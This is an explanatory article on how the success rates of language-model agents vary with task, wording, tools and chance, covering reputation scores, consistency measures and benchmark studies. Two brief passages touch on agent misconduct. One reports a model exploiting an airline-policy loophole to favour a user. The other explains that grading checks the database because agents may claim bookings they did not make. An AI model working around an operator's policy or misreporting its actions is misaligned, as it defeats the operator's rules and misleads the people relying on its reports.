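# How the success of language-model agents varies with task, prompt wording and tool setup

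## Agents, success rates and one-number reputation

A language-model agent is a computer system in which a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions and other software carries them out. Such agents fix bugs, change airline bookings and search databases. People choosing between agents want to know how often each one succeeds. A reputation system summarizes this in one number per agent, computed from its past jobs. How useful that number is depends on how much an agent's success rate changes with the task, the wording of the request and the surrounding software.

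*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives the example of a marketplace where an agent has completed 500 debugging jobs and succeeded at 92% of them, according to automated tests. A client considering it for a security audit of a smart contract (a program that holds and moves cryptocurrency), with $10 million at stake, has to judge whether the debugging record predicts how the audit will go. A newer rival has done only 50 debugging jobs, with 88% success, but it has also done 30 security audits, with 85% success as judged by human experts.

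Chishti and colleagues would ignore the debugging record when choosing an auditor. They invented the figures to illustrate a design, so the case is not evidence about real agents. Their rule may be too strict, because debugging and auditing both require close reading of code and some skill probably carries over, though how much would have to be measured.

### One run, from instruction to success test

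*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a set of tests of how well language models build agents, includes an airline-reservation agent with 50 test conversations from an older benchmark, τ²-bench. A simulated customer writes that she wants to move her flight to Friday. Software around the model combines the airline's rules, a list of available tools and the customer's message into the text that the model will read. The model cannot look up her booking itself, so it responds with text requesting the lookup. The software queries the database, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This cycle repeats until the software ends it. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same cycle in Codex, the company's coding agent.

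Here, *model* means the trained language model alone. The *harness* is the software around it, which supplies instructions and tools, manages the text the model sees, runs its actions and decides when to stop. An *agent* is the two together. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives the common formula "Agent = Model + Harness". Many researchers say "scaffold" for harness, but others use "scaffold" only for the instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the loop that runs them.

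Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, formally define a harness as three procedures. The first builds the model's input from the current state, which includes the history, the files and the remaining budget. The model then draws a response at random from a probability distribution that depends on that input. The second procedure executes the response and updates the state, and the third decides whether to stop. Changing any of these procedures can change what the same model does. Because the model's responses are random, two runs that start identically can also end differently.

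A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task. To grade a reservations run, the benchmark software replays a reference list of correct actions on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left behind. The run scores 1 if the two databases match and the agent told the customer every required fact, and 0 otherwise. The agent's claim to have completed an action doesn't affect the score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, which is tested by checking whether the reservation exists in the database.

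The *success rate* is the share of runs that pass a test, so its accuracy depends on the test. In *AppSci-Bench*, a language model also judges whether the reservations agent followed company policy, but that judgement does not count towards the score. A test can also fail a run that serves the user well. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench flight-booking task as written because it found a policy loophole that gave the user a better result.

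An agent's success rate also depends on the task. An agent might succeed in 90% of runs at one task and 50% at another. With equal numbers of runs at each, its overall rate is 70%, which is too low for the first task and too high for the second.

### The beta reputation score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, designed a way to turn a record into a number for online commerce, where strangers had to decide whether to deal with one another. Their method treats a party's probability of success, p, as unknown. Before any evidence arrives, every value of p between 0 and 1 counts as equally plausible; statisticians call this a uniform prior. After s successes and f failures, the plausibility of each value is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^f. That curve is a beta distribution, and its mean serves as the score:

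Beta(s + 1, f + 1), with mean (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

An agent with 8 successes and 2 failures gets Beta(9, 3) and a score of 9/12, or 0.75, compared with a raw rate of 0.80. The prior pulls the estimate toward one half, as if the agent had one extra success and one extra failure. The distribution's standard deviation, about 0.12, measures the uncertainty in the estimate. With 80 successes and 20 failures, the score would be 0.79 and the standard deviation 0.04.

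Each new job adds one to either the success count or the failure count. If the agent succeeds at its eleventh job, the distribution becomes Beta(10, 3) and the score rises to 0.77. If it fails, the distribution becomes Beta(9, 4) and the score falls to 0.69. The distribution after one batch of jobs serves as the prior for the next, as *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021) sets out, so only the two counts need to be stored.

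The method is still in use. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) applies it to language-model agents that negotiate with one another repeatedly. A language model counts favourable and unfavourable events in the public transcript, and ordinary code computes the score.

All of this rests on the strong assumption that each party has one fixed probability of success, which applies to every interaction, as ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone state in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*. *Trust beyond reputation* (2011) adds that the interactions are independent, which makes a record of jobs equivalent to repeated tosses of one biased coin.

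ElSalamouny and colleagues note that many researchers regard the assumption of a fixed success probability as a serious limitation. Their own concern is that the probability changes over time. The usual remedy is forgetting, in which the system multiplies the old evidence by a factor below one before adding each new outcome. Five successes in a row normally give a score of 6/7, about 0.86. With a factor of 0.5 they give about 0.75, and one failure after that lowers the score to just below 0.5, whereas the ordinary score would still be 0.75. Forgetting weights evidence only by age, so it doesn't distinguish a debugging job from an audit that the agent did the same afternoon.

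In the marketplace example, the debugging specialist's 460 successes and 40 failures give it a score of 0.92. Its rival, with debugging and audits pooled, gets about 0.86. A client who goes by the score gives the audit to the specialist, which has never done one. A careful client could set a higher threshold for a job with more at stake, but that would exclude the rival first. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) allows for such thresholds by separating reputation, an agent's public record, from trust, the threshold that each client sets for a particular job.

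Pooling does less harm when an agent keeps receiving the same mix of jobs, a condition that "When a one-number reputation misleads" takes up.

### Ability minus difficulty

A better description lets the probability of success differ from task to task. Percentages are awkward for this, because an agent at 50% can gain 10 percentage points but an agent at 95% cannot. Statisticians therefore use *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and log-odds of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to chances of about 73%, 88% and 95%. Equal steps on this scale add fewer percentage points as success nears certainty, and no sum of effects can push a probability past 100%.

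The simplest model on this scale comes from educational testing, where it bears the name of the statistician Georg Rasch:

log-odds of success = agent's ability − task's difficulty

When ability equals difficulty, the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding. The predictions depend only on the gap between the two, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change them. Researchers fix the scale by convention, for example by setting the average ability to zero.

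*CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive security work, fitted this model to current agents. For its three tiers of agents, the predicted chances of success were 77%, 61% and 42% on a task of median difficulty, and 55%, 37% and 21% on a task one unit of log-odds harder. The chances fall by a different number of points for each tier, but the tiers stay in the same order.

The model's main assumption is that fixed order. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) explains, for planning problems, that a single ability per test-taker means tasks differ only in how hard they are. An agent that succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones is consistent with this model, but it violates the beta score's assumption of one success probability.

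In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) estimated one ability for each of 497 agents and one difficulty for each of 5,230 tasks. They point out that a task's estimated difficulty can partly reflect an overly strict test or a task that nobody could complete, and that an agent's estimated ability can partly reflect the quality of its harness and tools. Their model fitted well by a common measure. In 94% of comparisons between a successful run and a failed one, it had given the successful run the higher chance of success. But they also show that the measure is forgiving, since treating all tasks as equally difficult still got 72% of the comparisons right. Even when the overall fit is good, particular agents may be unusually good or bad at particular tasks.

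### When the ranking reverses

To allow for that, the model needs one more term:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty + interaction

A *main effect* is the average influence of one factor over all levels of the others. The *interaction* is specific to one combination, such as a particular agent on a particular task. In the made-up example below, agent A has an ability of 1.5 and agent B 1.0, while debugging has a difficulty of 0 and auditing 1.

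| Agent and task | Ability − difficulty | Success rate without interaction | Interaction | Success rate with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, debugging | 1.5 | 82% | +0.5 | 88% |
| B, debugging | 1.0 | 73% | −0.5 | 62% |
| A, auditing | 0.5 | 62% | −0.5 | 50% |
| B, auditing | 0.0 | 50% | +0.5 | 62% |

Without the interaction, A is the better choice for both jobs. Adding it makes A far better at debugging but B better at auditing. The main effects are unchanged, so A's log-odds, averaged over the two tasks, are still half a unit above B's. B is ahead on audits because the interactions there favour it by a full unit, twice A's lead in ability. If each agent did 50 jobs of each kind, A would end with a beta score of about 0.69 and B with about 0.62, and a client who relied on those scores would wrongly send audits to A.

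Some apparent interactions matter less. In the column without interactions, A leads by 9 percentage points in debugging and 12 in auditing because the same difference in log-odds can be a different number of percentage points. But a reversed ranking remains under any change of scale that keeps higher success rates above lower ones.

The same arithmetic applies to the parts of an agent. Wang and colleagues write an agent's average score on a set of tasks as the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the model, an effect of the harness, an interaction between the two, and the deviation of the individual repetition. The interaction reflects whether a harness suits some models better than others.

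Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, left that interaction out and modelled an agent's ability as the sum of a model part and a harness part. They then predicted the results of withheld pairings, using only pairings in which the same models and harnesses appeared separately. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, the sum ranked a successful run above a failed one 93% of the time, compared with 95% for a model fitted to all the results, including the withheld ones. Addition therefore works well as a first approximation, although predictions based only on how often other agents solved each task reached 85%. Ge and colleagues warn that addition may stop working as companies train models together with specialised harnesses.

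### Which agent does the score describe?

The *rated party* is whatever a reputation score is assigned to. It can be a model, regardless of the harness it runs in, or a complete agent, including its harness. This choice determines what counts as variation within one party.

A model might succeed in 8 of 10 runs in one harness and 3 of 10 in another. If the model is the rated party, all 20 runs go into one record with a score of 12/22, or 0.55, and the gap between the harnesses counts as variation within a single party. If complete agents are the rated parties, there are two records, with scores of 0.75 and 0.33, and the same gap counts as a difference between agents. Both methods are valid, but a marketplace has to say which one it uses. A product name is particularly hard to rate because its owner can replace the model, the harness or both while keeping the old record.

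A rated party's results can vary with chance, the task, the wording of the request and the tool setup, even when the party itself stays the same. By chance, the same agent can get different results when it repeats a task under the same conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose tests for agents that include changes to wording and tool setup. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" mean the same thing, and a dependable agent should handle both. The tool setup changes when a database returns its fields in a different order, a tool's parameter has a new name, or a service fails to respond. Larger changes to the tools can amount to a new harness, which starts a new record if the score is attached to the complete agent.

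## Different results when the same task is repeated

We can be confident that a new wording or tool has a real effect only if the effect is larger than the chance variation between identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested every combination of three models, two harnesses and two sampling settings, running each of the twelve through the whole benchmark ten times. The gap between a combination's highest and lowest success rates ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent averaged 23.9%, with scores from 21.4% to 26.4%. If a developer tests a new version once and sees a gain of two or three points, the gain may be due to chance.

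### Why identical runs diverge

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software converts the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at temperature 1 and an 88% chance at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

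Even so, repeated runs can differ, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of addition can change the last digit. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A company serving a model to many customers processes their requests in batches, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that batching changes the order in which the hardware adds. If two tokens are almost tied, a change in the last digit can determine which one the model picks. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) demonstrates this with a single prompt. When a small model processed the prompt in a batch of eight copies, its output matched the output from running the prompt alone until token 58, while larger batches reproduced the original output.

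In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation between passes for any of the six agents, and it cut one agent's average success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Results can also differ because of changes outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, list web pages that change, databases that other people update and services that time out. Developers can make random draws repeatable by fixing the number that starts the random sequence, but results can still differ if a web page has changed.

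A small difference between runs can grow because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs, both at temperature zero, in which an agent had to add a feature to Django, a framework for building websites. The model's first 93 tokens were the same in both. In one run, the agent then searched a single file, which it treated as the right one, and eventually put the new code in the wrong place. In the other, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. Most runs diverge within the first 1% of their length, so in a long task the difference can affect many later steps. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, found the largest variation between runs on complex tasks that span several applications.

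### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each succeed in 70% of runs. The steady agent solves the same 70% of tasks every time and always fails the rest, while the erratic agent has a 70% chance of solving any task on each run. Two measures distinguish them.

Rabanser and colleagues define *outcome consistency* as

the mean over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the agent's success rate on one task. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In their example, an airline's agent gets the same refund request five times, approves it three times and refuses it twice. That task contributes only 0.04, whichever answer is correct.

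The second measure, *pass^k*, is the chance that k independent runs of the same task all succeed. If a single run of a task succeeds with probability p, pass^k for that task is p^k, and a benchmark's pass^k is the average of p^k over its tasks. By contrast, *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 70% | 70% |
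| pass^3 | 70% | 0.7³ = 34.3% |
| pass@3 | 70% | 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.16 |

If each agent does 100 different jobs once, both can expect about 70 successes and a beta score of about 0.70. The difference between the agents can appear only when they repeat the same job.

Real agents can differ in this way too. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, Qwen3.7-Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash had average success rates of 58.9% and 59.4%. Their pass^3 values were 50.7% and 42.5%, so Qwen3.7-Max was clearly more dependable despite its slightly lower average. In failed runs, models often missed steps they were able to perform. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the steps missing from failed runs appeared in another of the model's runs of the same task.

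An agent that fails every task has a perfect outcome consistency of 1, so the figure means little without the success rate. Outcome consistency is also too high on average when there are few runs. An agent with a true 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs per task it would score about 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure. Researchers avoid a similar bias in pass^k by counting combinations of runs. If an agent succeeds in 4 of 5 runs, 4 of the 10 possible sets of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 for that task is 40%.

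### How consistent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The second was a set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, that remained after the removal of 24 tasks in which other researchers had found errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

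Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones were not reliably more consistent across both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task. Repeated failure may also be part of the explanation, since some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions because they failed them every time.

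Over the same two years, success rates rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. The reliability score averages how consistently an agent performs when a task is repeated, how well it copes with paraphrased requests and disrupted tools, and how well its stated confidence predicts success. Consistency was among the parts that improved least.

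Results from later in 2026 show that newer models differ considerably in consistency. *CWE-bench* gave each agent four attempts at 250 security tasks. The average success rates of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were within three points of each other, but Astra succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 44 tasks, compared with 66 for Opus 5.5. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in unfamiliar code, found the same pattern. Opus 5.5 earned full marks in 26.6% of runs and Astra in 23.4%. Astra earned them in all five runs on 15 tasks and Opus 5.5 on only 9, but Opus 5.5 earned them at least once on 47 tasks and Astra on 36. Opus 5.5 therefore suits a client who can check several attempts and keep a good one, while Astra suits a client who needs the only attempt to work.

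*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) repeated 507 business tasks 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs. It solved 241 tasks every time, 106 never, and the other 160 only some of the time. Astra's average success rate was eight percentage points lower, but it solved almost the same share of tasks in all 20 runs. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% every time.

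*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, repeating tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. The table compares pass^k in these studies with what it would be if every task had the agent's average chance of success, as it does for the erratic agent.

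| Study and model | Runs (k) | Average success | pass^k | pass^k if all tasks were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AeroCopilotBench*, Qwen3.7-Max | 3 | 58.9% | 50.7% | 20% |
| *AeroCopilotBench*, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3 | 59.4% | 42.5% | 21% |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 35% |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, GPT-5 | 3 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | under 0.1% |
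| *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 58.3% | 46.9% | under 0.1% |

All six are closer to the steady agent than to the erratic one. Much of the variation hidden by an average success rate therefore comes from stable differences between tasks, but on a smaller, still substantial group of tasks, an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on another.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tried to remove the randomness by running three smaller models at temperature zero, with software that prevents batching from affecting the output. Two became more reliable and one became less reliable, and all three still failed some tasks they had solved in another run. Clearer instructions helped more consistently. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state exactly what would count as success, pass^3 rose from 45% to 58% for GPT-5 and from 61% to 67% for Claude. They took the extra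 detail from the grading software, which an ordinary user could not do. Still, the gain suggests that some of the variation comes from agents interpreting vague requests in different but reasonable ways.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found a similar effect of vagueness in agents that call software tools such as calendars and email. Six models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, attempted 19 tasks ten times each. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so all the variation came from the models. Runs of the same task mostly used the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The details passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates, were less consistent, with a similarity of 0.69 overall and 0.52 on deliberately vague tasks.

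Differences in the details did little harm, because many of the variations were equivalent ways of asking for the same thing. The choice of tools mattered more. When a model's sequence of tools was most similar from run to run, 90% of runs were correct, compared with 61% when it was least similar. This correlation may not be causal, because difficult tasks could cause both the varied sequences and the errors.

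### Steady averages, unsteady tasks

In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, Khurana (2026) ran a data-processing agent three times on 100 questions from DBBench, a benchmark of database queries. The experiment used three models, all at temperature zero.

| Model | Tasks solved in each pass | Standard deviation | Solved every time | Never solved | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68, 70, 70 | 1.2 points | 65 | 28 | 7 |
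| DeepSeek-3.2 | 60, 60, 64 | 2.3 points | 49 | 29 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 56, 51, 50 | 3.2 points | 38 | 41 | 21 |

DeepSeek had 60 successes in each of its first two passes, but the counts by query type show that at least four tasks went from success to failure and at least four went from failure to success.

The totals stay steady because independent changes in task results tend to cancel. A task with success rate p adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the total, so a task that always succeeds or always fails adds nothing. For a task with mixed results over three runs, the best estimate of p(1 − p) is one third. DeepSeek's 22 mixed tasks should give the total a standard deviation of √(22/3), or 2.7 tasks, close to the 2.3 that Khurana observed. The same calculation gives 1.5 for Sonnet and 2.6 for GPT-4o.

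Adding tasks makes the average even steadier, but it doesn't make the result on any single task more predictable. The erratic agent's overall success rate would have a standard deviation of 4.6 points on a benchmark of 100 tasks and 0.5 points on a benchmark of 10,000. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the least consistent scores within tasks of any model, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points, but the most stable overall score.

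When a client has an agent run the same job every night, the success rate that matters is the agent's rate on that job, not its average across tasks. One past success is weak evidence of that rate. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran benchmark tasks five times and found that only 12 of the 24 tasks that passed at least once passed every time.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, use a standard approximation for the number of runs each agent needs:

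runs per agent = 16 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

An 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 16 × s² / d² passes through the benchmark, where s is the standard deviation of an agent's score on the whole benchmark and d is the size of the difference. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation was typically 1.5 points, so detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 × 1.5² / 5² = 1.44 passes, or two in practice. Across the range of standard deviations they observed, it takes between one and three. With the typical standard deviation, a 2-point difference takes about nine passes and a 1-point difference about 36.

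Two passes over the 500 tasks take 1,000 runs, and the result applies only to those tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the total variance of a model's results into variation between repeated answers to one question and variation between questions. All of the erratic agent's variance (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21) is between repeated answers, and all of the steady agent's is between questions. Repeating tasks averages out only the variation between repeated answers, so a tester also needs more tasks to learn how an agent would do on others of the same sort.

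A reputation system faces a harder problem, because its agents usually do different jobs for different clients. Each job succeeds or fails, and the variance of the result is about 0.2 when the success rate is between 70% and 75%. Telling a 70% agent from a 75% agent takes 16 × 0.2 / 0.05², or about 1,300 jobs per agent. If both agents did the same jobs, the difficulty of the jobs would cancel out of the comparison. By Wang's rule of thumb, this halves the variance of the difference, so about 640 shared jobs would be enough.

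Comparing agents on a single task can also require many runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six combinations of harness and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between runs of one combination was larger than the gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. In comparisons of two harnesses on the same model, with three runs of each, the weaker harness came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. However, keeping the best valid program from three runs improved the typical result by nearly as much as the gap between the best and worst combinations.

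## Uneven success across kinds of task

When an agent repeatedly fails a task, the task may be hard for every agent or just for this one. The made-up success rates below show why a client needs to know which.

| Agent | Drafting contracts | Reading charts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| B | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| C | 75% | 60% | 67.5% |

A is the better choice for both jobs. Charts are harder than contracts for both agents. A's odds of success are 9 on contracts and 1 on charts, while B's are 3 and 1/3, so the odds fall ninefold for each agent. In the log-odds formula, this is a difference in task difficulty with no interaction between agent and task.

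A is a better choice than C for contracts but a worse one for charts, even though A has the higher average. C's odds fall only by half, from 3 to 1.5. Difficulty that all agents share affects how much success a client can expect, and so whether to use an agent at all, but only a weakness specific to one agent changes which agent is best.

Agent A's results are the same in both comparisons. More results from A alone can't show whether its success rate on charts is low because chart tasks are hard or because A is bad at them. Finding out requires testing other agents on the same tasks.

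Some difficulties seem to affect all current systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed experts for *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, which identifies eight obstacles that still prevent AI from automating most intellectual work. One is that some work is hard to check. Developers improve models by rewarding correct answers, which is easier in mathematics and coding than in business strategy, where the effects of a decision can take a long time to appear. If most developers train models this way, their models will tend to share this weakness.

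Long tasks are another shared difficulty, because small errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, makes errors independently and never corrects them, it completes 90% of 10-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. Under the same assumptions, an agent that gets 99.5% of steps right completes 95% of the 10-step tasks and 61% of the 100-step tasks. Both do much worse on the longer tasks, but the second agent is still better at both lengths.

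### The consultant experiment

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) uses it for the uneven boundary of what AI can do. Two tasks may look equally difficult to a professional, yet AI helps with one and worsens the results of the other.

The consultants first did a task without AI as a baseline. Dell'Acqua and colleagues then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on writing prompts. About half the consultants did 18 tasks in developing a new shoe for a niche market, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. In pretests, GPT-4 had done such work well from simple instructions.

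The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, based on a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the conclusion. The researchers designed this case so that consultants would do well and GPT-4 would struggle without considerable guidance.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt course |
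|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Quality of shoe tasks, from 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Correct brand recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Coherence rating of brand recommendation | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the work on average than those without it and worked 25.1% faster, but on the brand case they were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The consultants who took the prompt course did worst on that case. They were ten points below the other AI group, although that gap is small enough to be chance.

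The AI groups' brand recommendations were wrong more often but were rated more coherent. A reputation system based on clients' impressions could therefore reward an agent for jobs it did badly.

The experiment measured people who used AI and could overrule it, rather than agents working alone. GPT-4 is also long out of date, so the figures don't describe what current agents can do. They don't show how common such failures were either, because the researchers chose a single case that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. Because the experiment included only one model, it can't show whether the brand case was hard for all models of the time or only for GPT-4.

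### Uneven compared with whom?

A jagged frontier is uneven relative to people's expectations. Morris, Altman and colleagues quantify this in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026). For each task, they calculate how many human standard deviations the model's score is above or below the average human score. They cap extreme values, for example at 3 and −3, so that one superhuman skill doesn't dominate. The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of these values across tasks. A model that is better than people by the same amount on every task, or worse by the same amount on every task, has an index of 0.

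Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better on average and less jagged, because it improved most where its predecessor was weakest. Two tasks are far too few to characterize a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as a worked example.

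The example also shows that jaggedness differs from agent-specific weakness. Relative to people, both models are better at the mathematics than at the puzzles, but Gemini 3 Pro scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on both. The older model's weakness on the puzzles therefore matters when deciding whether to give them to it or to a person, but not when choosing between the two models. If every agent had the same jagged profile, the frontier would be very important for dividing work between people and AI and irrelevant to choosing among agents.

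### Current agents at an AI company

Success rates vary widely by kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that from August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without human intervention in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. The estimate was 25% for tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

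OpenAI also grouped tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These differences can be compared in log-odds. The gap between monitoring and serving code at the same company is 2.4 units, about twice the gain from March to October, which was between 1.0 and 1.3 units for both the shorter and the longer tasks. The gap between shorter and longer tasks in October was only 0.5 units. Length could still explain part of the gap between monitoring and serving code, if the serving tasks tended to be longer.

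The rates are hard to interpret because researchers chose which tasks to delegate. If they delegate monitoring routinely but serving code only when it is tedious or difficult, the gap in success rates will exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of work. If they keep the hardest serving jobs for themselves, the gap will understate it. OpenAI cautions that changes in what researchers delegated could also explain some of the improvement since March.

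The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed by OpenAI criticized the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". These complaints fit AISI's point about work that is hard to check. The published rates don't compare different agents on the same tasks. A research manager at OpenAI can use them to decide to expect more from an agent that watches training runs than from one that writes serving code, but not to tell whether another company's agent would be better at serving code.

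### Easy questions that models get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examines uneven ability using questions that most people find easy. One shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Others involve simple arithmetic, everyday physics or following an instruction about format.

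The exam has 544 questions in groups of four close variants, which Kelly and colleagues call families. They tested 18 models from leading companies several times on each question. The models answered without tools or an agent's harness, so the results are for the models alone.

The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. All five solved every family of questions when one success among several attempts was enough. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants, their scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

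Weaker models had much larger gaps between solving a family of questions at least once and solving it consistently. Kelly and colleagues give detailed results for 12 models, including smaller, faster and cheaper ones. All 12 solved at least 98.5% of families at least once, but their consistent success ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A client who checked only whether a model could ever answer such questions would see almost no difference between them.

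Across the models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception. Letting models reason for longer before answering helped much less on visual questions than on questions about text and symbols. Models from several companies failed the mug and neon questions, which suggests that they share some difficulty with visual perception. The 73% figure isn't enough to show this, because it also depends on how many of the questions are visual.

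Kelly and colleagues looked for failures, so the exam doesn't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and only if the failure would surprise people. Models would probably score higher on a random sample of equally simple questions. The exam is better evidence that such failures persist in the best models and cluster in one kind of task.

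### The case for one general ability

If each model had mostly its own pattern of strengths and weaknesses, its score on one benchmark would be little help in predicting its score on another. In the extreme case, every benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability, which *AI Cartography* (2026) describes as the naive assumption behind many leaderboards. At the opposite extreme, one general ability explains everything that benchmark scores have in common.

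Researchers test these ideas with factor analysis, a method that psychologists developed to study human intelligence. They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale every column to have the same average and a variance of 1, and then look for one underlying quantity, or factor, that accounts for as much of the variance as possible. As *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains, the method separates what tasks share from what is particular to each:

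standardized score = loading × general ability + specific part

A benchmark's *loading* measures how strongly it reflects the general factor. A loading of 1 would mean that the benchmark measures only that factor, and 0 would mean that the two are unrelated.

*AGC-Bench* (2026), which tests creativity in six areas, shows how the calculation works. Each area contributes a variance of 1, so the total is 6. Across 83 models, one factor accounts for 4.89 of that, or 81.5%. Random numbers also contain some accidental patterns, but in 95% of 1,000 tables of random numbers, the largest factor accounted for no more than 1.53. Without story writing, one factor still accounts for 81.4% of the variance in the other five areas.

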